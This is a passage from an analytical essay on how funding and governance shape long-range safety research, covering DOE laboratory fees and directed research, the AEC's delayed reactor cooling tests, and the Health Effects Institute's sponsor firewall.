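The government reimburses an operator's allowable costs and pays a management fee on top. An operator that drops a long safety study therefore does not keep the savings, unlike the private owner in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. The operator gains only if the decision raises its fee or its chance of keeping the contract.

The fees are small compared with the budgets. Glauthier and colleagues put the average available fee at 1.76 per cent of a laboratory's DOE funding. At the three weapons laboratories, the available fee was $28.1 million for Sandia, $45.9 million for Lawrence Livermore and $63.4 million for Los Alamos.

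DOE's Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories, grades each of them yearly against eight goals. The grades help determine the operator's fee and can earn it extra years on its contract. Every organisation that spends more than $1 million at a laboratory contributes to its science grade, and the office weights each organisation's opinion by how much it spends. So the largest sponsors choose much of the work and then have the most influence on how it is graded. The people whom a laboratory's research protects have no influence on the grade unless an agency pays for work on their behalf.

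An operator may care more about keeping its contract than about the fee. Contracts can stay with the same operator for decades. In July 2026, DOE signed a new five-year agreement with UChicago Argonne, the existing operator of Argonne National Laboratory (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). At Sandia, some DOE officials concluded that the laboratory had used federal money to pay a consultant to lobby for an extension of Lockheed Martin's contract, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014). The consultant denied lobbying. DOE ordered Sandia to return the money.

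### The laboratories' own research money

The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, let laboratories keep some money for their staff's own ideas, partly to hold on to good scientists. DOE made this a formal programme in 1985 and later named it laboratory-directed research and development. A laboratory raises the money by adding a percentage to the cost of all its other work. Its scientists compete for the money through peer review, and DOE checks each winning project before work begins. CRENEL thought these checks conflicted with a relationship of trust, but the laboratories and DOE said the checks were not a burden.

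Under the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*, the Secretary of Energy may authorise contractor-operated laboratories to use up to 6 per cent of their DOE funding for such research. Since the defence act for 2016, the weapons laboratories have instead had to spend between 5 and 7 per cent. According to AIP's *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review*, the programme's director at Los Alamos said Congress had never before set a minimum.

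In fiscal year 2025 the laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 projects, which was 4.25 per cent of their other costs. The three weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of this money, averaging 5.6 per cent. The other laboratories averaged 2.9 per cent, and Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory, spent 0.7 per cent. Most directors therefore stay well below the cap. CRENEL heard that directors worried about their overhead rates, and that laboratories already devoted to basic science had less need of a separate fund. Raising the cap would mainly help the weapons laboratories.

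The amount of research a laboratory can fund under the percentage cap depends on whether it must charge overhead to these projects. Before 2006, laboratories could spend up to 6 per cent and did not charge overhead, so $1 million of other work could support $60,000 of research. Congress then required them to charge overhead and raised the cap to 8 per cent. At a laboratory with an overhead rate of 80 per cent, that left about $44,000 for research. When Congress returned the cap to 6 per cent in 2014, the amount fell to about $33,000, little more than half what the same percentage had supported before 2006. Congress has since barred the weapons laboratories from using this money for general overhead, first as a trial and then permanently in the defence act for 2023. In an *Audit* for the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, the Defense Contract Audit Agency questioned more than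 $63 million of management fee connected with Livermore's directed research in fiscal year 2021. Auditors question a cost when they want it justified, which does not prove misuse.

The programme does fund speculative research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists high-risk, potentially high-value work among its aims, and the programme funded some of the early work on the Human Genome Project. CRENEL's favourite example was at Lawrence Berkeley, where projects costing $484,000 laid the groundwork for a $250 million DOE bioenergy institute and a $500 million contract from British Petroleum. Fraunhofer reports similar successes for its internal programmes, and the Berkeley example has the same limit as evidence.

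Other features make the fund better at starting long-range safety research than at sustaining it. The average project cost about $380,000 in 2025, enough for a small team to test an idea. DOE's rules, as Glauthier and colleagues summarised them, also forbid a laboratory to use the fund to replace money that Congress or DOE has limited for a programme, so a director could not use it to continue a twenty-year health study that Congress cut in its eighth year. Sponsors also keep some influence over how the money is spent. By law, Homeland Security's contribution must support that department's missions, and DOE assures Congress every year that projects relevant to each group of customers received at least as much as the group paid in. The published totals divide projects among defence, non-defence and homeland security missions, so they don't show how much went to safety research.

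The weapons laboratories have also done long-term research on questions that mattered to their owner. With no nuclear tests since the early 1990s, the government needed to know whether the plutonium cores of its warheads would deteriorate with age. Los Alamos and Livermore started from different hypotheses, competed fiercely, and both concluded that the cores were much more stable than scientists had thought. The government supported this work steadily because it owns the warheads and would suffer the consequences if they failed, so it valued an answer that would take years to get. The research was mostly about reliability, but the same reason for supporting it probably applies to safety.

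### New operators at Los Alamos and Livermore

The University of California had run Los Alamos and Livermore since they were founded. Congress ordered a competition for the contracts in 2004, and partnerships that included the university and Bechtel, an engineering and construction company, took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. Before the competition, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for advice on how to protect the laboratories' science during the change. The National Research Council responded with *Maintaining High Scientific Quality at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004).

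Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, kept the same operator through these years, so it can serve as a rough comparison. The figures come from the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator before | University of California | University of California | Lockheed Martin |
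| Operator after | University of California, Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox, URS | The same four and Battelle | Lockheed Martin |
| Yearly fee before | Under $10 million | Under $10 million | About $25 million |
| Yearly fee after | About $60 million | About $40 million | About $25 million |

NNSA had raised the fees to attract industrial bidders, but fees were only part of the extra cost. The federal government also had to contribute $30 million to the employee pension funds at each laboratory, and the new operator of Los Alamos had to pay a state tax from which the university had been exempt. The National Research Council put the total effect on the laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year. For Livermore, the Council estimated $70 million, while the laboratory's director said $130 million. Either amount is large for a laboratory that received $1.15 billion from DOE in 2010. The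 rise in the fee, about $35 million, accounts for between a quarter and a half of Livermore's extra cost.

Budgets did not grow to cover these costs, so less money was left for research. This is the clearest effect of changing the operator. Taxpayers lost less than Livermore did, because the government saved on its contributions to the university's pension system and did not pass the savings on to the laboratory.

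Staff feared that managers would favour whatever work earned the fee. The National Research Council committee held open meetings at both laboratories without management present and asked dozens of scientists for specific cases, but none supplied one. The committee also found very little in the contracts about how to manage science, and typically 10 per cent or less of the performance fee depended on scientific quality. NNSA's site manager at Livermore said that 70 per cent of the fee there depended on performance. If so, scientific quality was worth at most about $2.8 million a year to the operator, too little either to distort research much or to encourage it.

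The committee's reassurance has limits. It relied partly on the three laboratory directors, who convinced the committee that they were managing in the public interest but would be expected to say so in any case. The committee studied management, and the quality of the science was left to a later review. A bias against long-term work could also keep scientists from writing some proposals, and they would have trouble naming those. The committee's staffing figures are more solid. Turnover at Livermore peaked at about 5 per cent a year after the change and a round of layoffs, then fell, and Los Alamos had its largest postdoctoral programme ever.

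### The overseer's part

Scientists at all three laboratories, including Sandia, which had no new contract, said that NNSA had stopped setting problems for them to solve and started issuing detailed instructions. Managers spent their time on approvals for taking a computer off the site or buying office supplies. The National Research Council concluded that the new contracts at the other two laboratories could not have caused troubles common to all three.

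Sandia is a reasonable but imperfect comparison. It already had an industrial operator, so it can show the effect of changing operators but not the effect of having a company as the operator. Failures in safety, security and business practices at Los Alamos had attracted national criticism, and the committee thought the resulting distrust had spread to the other two laboratories, including Sandia. Some of the troubles that federal officials imposed on Sandia may therefore have begun with the operator of Los Alamos.

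The most serious result for research was a bias against experiments. Officials had become so averse to risk that getting an experiment approved could be onerous, which gave scientists a reason to choose work that didn't need approval. NNSA had also divided the weapons budget so finely that laboratories lost money they had once used for general research in support of the weapons mission. Neither change depended on which contractor ran the laboratory.

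Two more reviews mostly blamed the government. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the 2014 panel that Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies co-chaired regarded NNSA as the main culprit and faulted operators mainly for failing to hire top managers. Mies (2016) told Congress that the underlying problem was senior leaders' neglect of the nuclear mission since the end of the Cold War. The panel also thought the fee structure encouraged officials to check details instead of judging overall performance.

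CRENEL agreed about the fees and faulted both the laboratories and DOE. Laboratories hid emerging problems and their contacts with Congress, and DOE responded with more milestones and limits. CRENEL also found that relations varied widely. Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest got on much better with DOE than they had ten years earlier, so contractor operation need not lead to this kind of oversight. The commission recommended a fixed fee, citing the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where staff said that NASA's switch from an incentive fee had reduced bureaucracy. A fixed fee follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since the value of long-range science is hard to measure.

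The two reviews are less independent than they look, because Augustine sat on both and had once run Lockheed Martin, Sandia's operator. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected CRENEL's diagnosis in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, arguing that acting on it was unlikely to improve the most troubled laboratories.

Events at Los Alamos support the watchdog's view. In 2013 the National Research Council recommended that NNSA and Congress recognise that safety and security systems at the weapons laboratories no longer needed special attention. The next year, radioactive material escaped at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico. NNSA held Los Alamos partly responsible. It withheld more than 90 per cent of the operator's fee, paying $6.25 million, and took back a contract extension the operator had already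 earned, according to an article on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, a local campaign group. In 2018 a new partnership, Triad, won the contract. The University of California was again a member, while Bechtel bid with a different partner and lost, the Exchange Monitor reported.

The penalty was about $57 million. If a tenth of the whole available fee had depended on scientific quality, excellent science could have earned the operator about $6 million. Those sums give an operator good reason to prevent accidents, which is what the public wants. But strict laboratory safety rules can also hold back safety research, because the operator has some reason to avoid hazardous experiments, including those that would show how materials fail.

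### The push towards industry

From 1980 Congress pressed the laboratories to help American companies. It let government-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements in 1986, and did the same for contractor-operated ones in 1989. Under these agreements a laboratory and a company share the work, and the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but not cash. The company helps choose the topic, which gives industry a direct influence over public research that it lacks under the ordinary programmes.

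Sandia's $110 million agreement with SEMATECH gave American firms access to the laboratory's facilities and experts. CSIS dates the agreement to 1989, which seems early, because Congress allowed contractor-operated laboratories to sign such agreements only late that year. SEMATECH's accounts add to the doubt, showing only about half that amount for all university centres and national laboratories combined from 1988 to 1992. Either much of the work came later or Sandia itself contributed a large part of the $110 million.

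The two organisations also set up a centre at Sandia for designing chip-making tools. Sandia's staff worked one-to-one with small equipment makers on tool design, performance and reliability, and CSIS reports that the laboratory's abilities often exceeded what SEMATECH needed. Sandia, a weapons laboratory with great experience of hazardous materials, could have studied the chemicals in chip factories, but the partners apparently wanted better machines.

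In a 2001 study of the laboratories' patents, the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner tested the wider effort to commercialise laboratory research, which government reviews had often called a failure. They found that patenting rose substantially after the reforms, until the laboratories produced about as many patents per research dollar as universities did. Later patents cited the laboratories' patents at least as often as before, so the laboratories were not simply patenting weaker ideas.

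That is good evidence that pressure from Congress can change what laboratories produce, even under the same owner and operator. It is also some evidence that commercial work need not be of lower quality. But patents can't show what work scientists gave up, including any safety research. CRENEL wanted the laboratories to do much more for companies, and several now work with AI developers too.

### Looser oversight since 2025

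DOE has recently moved in the direction earlier reviews recommended. Glauthier (2016) was already pleased with its progress a year after CRENEL reported. In 2022, an internal NNSA panel went further on fees. It warned that paying operators each year for completing milestones can set national security against a company's profits, and it proposed five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance, the Exchange Monitor reported. Longer terms should help research that takes years to produce results, as long as the government does not set yearly targets within them.

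In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes to the rules for building projects at the laboratories and nuclear sites. Lower-level officials could approve projects of up to $300 million, and those between $300 million and $1 billion would face fewer independent reviews. A year later DOE had put the formal revision on hold (GAO, *Department of Energy*, 2026). In August 2026 DOE updated the directives for running the laboratories to streamline oversight and strengthen national security missions (Edwards, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, 2026).

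Lighter rules may make experiments easier to run, and so reduce the bias that worried the National Research Council, but they don't give anyone a new reason to choose safety research. The laboratories' sponsors still set most of the topics, and their priorities can change faster than long-range plans do. ExecutiveGov reported in July 2026 that NNSA had not updated its overall assessment of investment in science facilities at the weapons laboratories, even though its priorities had changed and could change again with advances in artificial intelligence.

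## Reactor safety research under an agency that promoted reactors

The government supported years of research on ageing plutonium because it owned the warheads and needed to know whether they would still work. It had less reason to welcome research on reactor accidents. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the national laboratories until 1975, had a legal duty both to promote commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. A finding that reactors were less safe than people thought would have helped the AEC's regulators but harmed the industry the agency was trying to build.

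*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) shows that the AEC gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promoting nuclear power, and much less to regulation. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The NRC paid for the book but gave him full access to the records and left the conclusions to him.

The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed reactor licence applications with advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts. But the staff had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's official history. The AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new reactors, controlled the money for safety research.

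### An accident that nobody had tested

In the usual American reactor, water flows between tens of thousands of thin fuel rods and carries away their heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the reactor has a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, because it needs the water to slow down neutrons, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system is a set of pumps and pressurised tanks that should flood the fuel with fresh water within about a minute.

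The AEC had relied on keeping reactors away from cities and putting each one inside a strong containment building. Then General Electric and Westinghouse began to compete on size. In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt plant, and within two years the manufacturers were designing 1,000-megawatt plants. An AEC task force under William Ergen, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported in 1967 that the molten fuel of such a reactor might break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a large reactor.

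The report still expressed confidence in the cooling systems. Six members of the task force came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen had warned the ACRS that this mix might make the conclusions too optimistic. The AEC then published the report with a press release that included none of its findings.

Manufacturers used computer programs to predict how their emergency cooling systems would behave, but the programs depended on several effects that no one had measured well. Escaping steam might push the emergency water away from the fuel. The metal casing of the fuel rods might swell and block the channels between them. Industry tests suggested that the swelling would not exceed 60 per cent, while Oak Ridge found that it could exceed 100 per cent. The casing could also react with steam, become brittle and shatter. Manufacturers thought it would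 withstand temperatures up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but Oak Ridge found serious damage after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

A laboratory can study each of these effects separately on a small rig. In a real accident they happen together, and the outcome depends on the size of the core and the layout of the pipes. The AEC therefore planned a loss-of-fluid test (LOFT) at its reactor testing station in Idaho, using a small reactor that would produce 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of what a large power station produces. Phillips Petroleum, which ran the project under contract, planned to work up to it in stages:

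1. drain a small electrically heated model, to study how the water escapes;
2. add emergency cooling to the same model;
3. drain the LOFT reactor with no nuclear fuel inside;
4. drain it with nuclear fuel inside and the emergency cooling working as designed;
5. repeat that test with the emergency water arriving too slowly.

Each stage would check the computer programs that engineers needed for the next one. In 1967 Phillips expected to finish in September 1972.

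### One director for reactors and safety

Milton Shaw ran the reactor development division from late 1964. He had worked for Admiral Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy, and shared Rickover's belief in strict quality control. Shaw thought good engineering and reliable back-up systems would prevent a meltdown, so he considered it a waste of money to study how one would unfold.

His priority was the breeder reactor, which turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the single congressional committee that oversaw the agency, wanted it too. In 1970 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

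Money was short because of the Vietnam war and new social programmes. The AEC spent more than $30 million a year on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors in the mid-1960s, but about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. Over the same period Shaw raised spending on breeder safety, which was $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Even if the whole 1970 breeder safety budget had been new money, it would barely account for the cut, so general austerity probably explains part of it.

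*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton University has put online, reports a more serious charge by Robert Gillette, a journalist at *Science*. He found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5 per cent of what Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. He indicated that Shaw's office had spent some of the money on developing the breeder. These numbers imply average appropriations of about $35 million a year, which fits Walker's figures.

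The AEC was willing to spend for decades on a reactor that no utility could yet buy, while it neglected a safety question about plants that utilities had already ordered. The neglected research had a fairly short horizon, because regulators needed the results before those plants opened, so the AEC's choices were not short-sighted in the usual sense.

The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending for the president, asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing so many reactors as safe. The AEC answered that it had issued permits to build the plants, not licences to operate them. The reply was fair, but the agency weakened its case for research each time it assured the public that reactors were safe.

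Manufacturers did not want more research either. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on reactor safety, told Shaw that the programme put too much emphasis on accidents with only a remote chance of happening. The companies also refused to pay for a larger share of the research because they thought the AEC, which had raised the questions, should pay to answer them. The ACRS wanted a larger programme that produced results before the new plants applied for operating licences. It could only advise, and Shaw ignored its requests for research on designs that could survive a meltdown.

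### Why the Idaho test was ten years late

The original plan was to destroy the LOFT reactor in a single test in the winter of 1968, but the first test with nuclear fuel did not take place until December 1978. Some of the delay had little to do with the AEC's interest in promoting reactors. In 1965 Phillips had to redesign the reactor because the industry had changed the metal of its fuel rods. Two years later the AEC changed the aim of the project from watching a meltdown to testing emergency cooling. The change was sensible, but it brought construction almost to a halt for two years.

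Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards for every part. He argued that if a faulty pump spoiled a test, no one could interpret the result. Phillips replied that a reactor built to break didn't need the parts of a commercial plant. Some suppliers refused to bid because the standards were so demanding, and the project eventually took its main pumps and valves from the *Savannah*, a retired nuclear-powered ship.

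The official histories disagree about who was to blame. Walker gives weight to Shaw's complaints that Phillips managed the project badly and recruited too few good engineers. Idaho National Laboratory blames Shaw, who stopped the work when it was about a tenth complete and then took years to decide what to do with it. Each account probably reflects the files its author used, since Walker worked largely from records in Washington. But in both accounts, nobody at headquarters treated the project as urgent. Walker thinks the effect of tight budgets on LOFT is unclear, whereas other safety experiments clearly stopped for lack of money.

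### The tests of 1970 and 1971

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers reached the second stage of their plan. They heated a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the water out through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break.

The result didn't prove that a real system would fail, because the model had only one loop of pipe. A commercial reactor had two to four, which gave the water more ways to reach the core. But the computer programs that regulators relied on to approve plants had not predicted the result.

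The head of the AEC's review of the problem then learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. The laboratory had also dismantled the model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. At Oak Ridge, the AEC cancelled the fuel rod experiments in June 1971, soon after they began to give troubling results. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, wrote back, "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work."

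The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. Seaborg then asked the president's budget office for money "on a crash basis" and got an offer of $2 million. One of his senior officials thought the AEC needed an extra $30 million to $40 million.

In June, before its own review was complete, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. After a pipe break, the fuel casing had to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C), and companies had to assume that the water injected in the first phase of the accident would miss the core. A few plants would have to cut power by up to 7 or 8 per cent. The AEC was under pressure to settle the matter because more than 50 applications were waiting and the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays.

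### What laboratory staff told the hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the interim rules in licensing cases. The AEC held national hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 to avoid arguing the question plant by plant. The hearings took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, according to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation.

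*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* sides with the critics but quotes the testimony at length. Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel rod work the AEC had cancelled, said that many colleagues shared his doubts about the rules. When asked for evidence, he read out the names of 28 people at AEC laboratories and headquarters. The list included only people he had talked to, so it can't show what most experts thought, but it does show that the doubts were not confined to a few dissenters.

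Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety work in Idaho for Aerojet, the contractor that had replaced Phillips. He described how headquarters reviewed reports before publication. Shaw's office had made Aerojet remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real emergency cooling systems. Haire believed the aim was to avoid public inquiries about safety. Asked whether his office was censoring reports, Shaw said that in a sense it was, because reports should be factual and not speculative. His concern about speculation was reasonable, but the regulators needed to know whether results from a nine-inch model applied to a real reactor, and the people who had run the tests were well placed to judge.

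Some witnesses' careers suffered because of their views. Morris Rosen, an AEC regulator who had criticised the interim rules in an internal memo with his deputy, Robert Colmar, lost his post and became an adviser. Haire moved to another job, though Aerojet denied that this was a reprisal. Aerojet's president had warned that an employee who damaged relations with the AEC might not keep the same position. Because contractors employed the research staff, the AEC didn't have to dismiss any of them itself.

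The final rules of December 1973 were slightly stricter than the interim ones. By then the AEC had told local licensing boards to set the issue aside and proceed with 17 new plants. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or cut their power (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The hearings had much more effect on who controlled safety research.

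### Weinberg's dismissal

Alvin Weinberg became research director of Oak Ridge in 1948 and director of the laboratory in 1955. During the hearings he assured James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor, that the laboratory's staff would testify honestly even where they contradicted the AEC's rules. He distrusted elaborate calculations that no one had checked in full-scale experiments, and he complained that the AEC had written the rules without involving the laboratories. He protected staff who had fallen out with Shaw by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not fund.

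Union Carbide, the contractor that ran Oak Ridge, told Weinberg in 1972 that it was firing him. National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008) links his dismissal to his disagreements with the AEC over nuclear energy, especially his growing concern about reactor safety. Weinberg gave a broader explanation in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995). He recalled that Shaw was single-minded about the breeder, while he preferred a reactor fuelled by thorium in molten salt because he thought it safer. Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, was also angry about a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. Weinberg agreed that the two men wanted him out but said he had left at an appropriate time. Safety was one of several disputes, so we can't tell whether it would have led to his firing on its own.

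### Taking safety research away from the developers

In May 1972 Howard Baker, a senator from Oak Ridge's home state of Tennessee, tried to move safety research out of Shaw's division. Schlesinger and senior members of the Joint Committee blocked him. Months earlier, Schlesinger had told the industry that the AEC should act as a "referee serving the public interest", but he did not apply this idea to the research budget.

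Within a few months of succeeding Schlesinger in 1973, Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, created a separate division for reactor safety research under Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the ACRS. Shaw soon left. Funding improved immediately, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium* (2024).

Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974. The act abolished the AEC and divided its work between two agencies from January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and the laboratories. The act also gave the NRC its own office to do or commission the research it needed for licensing and regulation, so it could now pay a laboratory for a safety study without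 asking the people developing reactors.

Safety research had already gained money and independence inside the AEC in 1973, so the 1974 split cannot explain all of the improvement. The split made those gains somewhat more permanent, since the next AEC chairman could have reversed Ray's reorganisation.

### What the later tests found

In the LOFT test of December 1978, the operators simulated the worst kind of pipe break. The computer program had predicted that the fuel would reach 1,350°F (730°C) and that the emergency system would restore cooling within 90 seconds. The fuel reached about 1,000°F (540°C), and cooling returned within 44 seconds.

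The AEC's confidence in emergency cooling looks largely justified in hindsight, but the critics were right that the agency lacked the evidence when it licensed the plants. LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor, though Idaho National Laboratory reports that the tests as a whole persuaded former doubters that engineers could apply the results to full-sized plants.

Three months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. About a third of the core melted. For more than a decade the dispute had centred on the sudden break of the largest pipe, but this accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Rockwell had been partly right that researchers were concentrating on the wrong accidents, although the lesson was to study more kinds of accident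 rather than to do less research.

The Idaho staff altered their model within 24 hours to simulate the damaged plant, and their results eased fears that a hydrogen bubble would explode. They could do this only because the NRC had kept the equipment and the team in place. LOFT then turned to small leaks. In 1983 the OECD took over its sponsorship and contributed to a $93 million programme. In July 1985 the researchers deliberately melted some of the fuel. It seemed likely that less radioactive material would reach the public after such an accident than the most extreme theories had suggested.

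### Long-range research inside the regulator

The research office's budget was largest around 1980, when it was paying for several big test facilities, and fell steeply over the next two decades. The decline is hard to interpret. Researchers had already answered some of the questions the facilities were built to study, and computer simulations had replaced other experiments. But an office that closes its facilities and loses the staff who ran them will be slower to respond to the next unexpected accident.

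Since the early 1990s the NRC has also had to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses. These companies don't choose the research, but they can complain to Congress about its cost. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, call the pressure on the agency in the 1990s a "near-death experience".

Much of the research now starts with a request from the NRC's licensing staff. This solves the problem of the 1960s, when regulators could not get the studies they wanted, but it favours questions that arise from current applications. The research office keeps only a small fund for longer-term ideas. In 1977 Congress told the ACRS to review the research programme every year, which let outside experts regularly point out what was missing. As in the 1960s, though, the committee could not redirect funding.

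Long-running safety research has survived where the hazard remained prominent. From its founding until at least 2008, the NRC studied how fires could prevent a plant from shutting down safely. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, two months after the agency opened, made the subject hard to ignore.

The industry also built up its own research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities founded in the early 1970s, when Congress was considering a federal research body funded by a levy on electricity. EPRI's members fund its work on the safety, cost and reliability of power plants. After Three Mile Island it set up a centre to analyse the accident, and it later worked with the NRC's research office to develop methods for assessing fire risk. Utilities had strong reasons to fund this work because one accident could shut down plants across the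 country. They have less interest in research that might lead to expensive changes at plants that are running well, so EPRI has added to the NRC's research but can't replace it.

The NRC is now under pressure to license reactors faster. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that the federal government has ordered a sweeping revision of the NRC's licensing rules to help increase the number of reactors. If the NRC has to decide sooner, it may find it harder to wait for the results of slow experiments, even without a duty to promote the industry.

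France has recently moved closer to the American arrangement. Its regulator made decisions while a separate public institute, the IRSN, gave expert advice and did research, until the two merged into a single authority on 1 January 2025. The government wanted quicker decisions as it prepared to build new reactors. Many of the institute's staff opposed the merger because they feared their advice would become less independent. Germany still keeps its experts in a separate company, GRS.

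The merger does not recreate Shaw's division, because it does not put French safety research under an agency that promotes reactors. The greater risk is that licensing work will take researchers' time, and that experts will find it harder to disagree in public with the authority that employs them. To limit the second problem, French law separates the people who write an assessment from those who make the decision. Rosen and Colmar had no such protection at the AEC, and the public learned of their objections only after the critics had threatened to sue for the documents.

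## Joint funding with sponsors kept off the board: the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, has rules meant to prevent sponsors from cancelling safety studies that produce unwelcome results, as Milton Shaw's office could at the AEC. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines jointly pay for HEI's core research on air pollution and health, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing individual studies. Because almost all of HEI's work is safety research, its sponsors can have little effect on the balance between safety and performance research, but they can affect which harms HEI studies and how far ahead it looks.

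### Why car makers agreed to pay

In the late 1970s, EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission standards and the science behind them, especially the first studies of carbon monoxide. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, called the research of that time "dueling, defensive science" in his talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*.

Congress made the dispute more urgent in 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act. EPA now had to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health, and manufacturers had to show that their products did not (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000, *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*). Having to show this was a heavy burden for the companies and did little for EPA, which did not trust their research.

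Charles Powers, a vice-president of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's office for vehicle pollution, proposed an independent institute and persuaded the heads of the big car companies to support it. HEI opened in 1980, with EPA and the vehicle industry each giving about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired its first board, which included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs.

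The 1977 law probably explains why the companies joined. Companies usually have reason to oppose studies that might show their products are harmful, but the law left car makers no way to avoid such studies. They could either pay for tests that EPA would not believe or pay half the cost of tests that it would. An industry without such a legal duty has much less reason to accept the same arrangement.

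### One study from proposal to publication

The table follows a study through the steps in the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

| Step | Who decides | What the sponsors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the board | EPA's administrator and the industry sponsors approve the members | Refuse a candidate, but not appoint their own employees |
| Appointing the committees | The board | No role |
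| Writing the five-year plan | HEI's leaders and staff, after consulting widely | Propose topics, and decide whether to renew their funding |
| Asking for proposals | The research committee and staff | Suggest ideas and comment on drafts |
| Choosing the study | Outside experts score proposals, the research committee recommends and the board approves | No role |
| Overseeing the work | The research committee, staff and outside auditors | No role |
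| Reviewing the results | A separate review committee, with outside reviewers | No role |
| Publishing | HEI, once the review committee approves the report | No role |

HEI signs a contract with each research team instead of giving it a grant. The contract lets HEI shape the scope of the work, ask teams to collaborate and obtain all the underlying data. Independent auditors check some studies halfway through, including those that regulators are likely to use.

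The team's final report has to cover every analysis, including those that found no effect. In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum, 2012), HEI's president testified to Congress that journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, which can make a pollutant look more harmful than it is. At least two biostatisticians take part in each review. The review committee had no part in choosing the study, so it has less reason to defend it. It writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI prints with the report. Researchers can also publish in journals.

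HEI does not recommend policies because its board fears that if HEI ever took a position, people would read its later findings as attempts to support that position.

Members of the two committees cannot work for a sponsor or have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. But Greenbaum argued against excluding scientists merely because industry or EPA had once paid for their work. That is sensible in a small field, though it means the firewall does not remove every financial tie. Because both sponsors must accept the board, neither can fill it with allies, but this requirement probably also keeps out people who have strongly criticised either one.

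The sponsors therefore have the most influence before any researcher applies. They have much less influence than SEMATECH's members had, but a sponsor that can shape the list of topics may not need to choose the studies.

### Findings that a sponsor did not want

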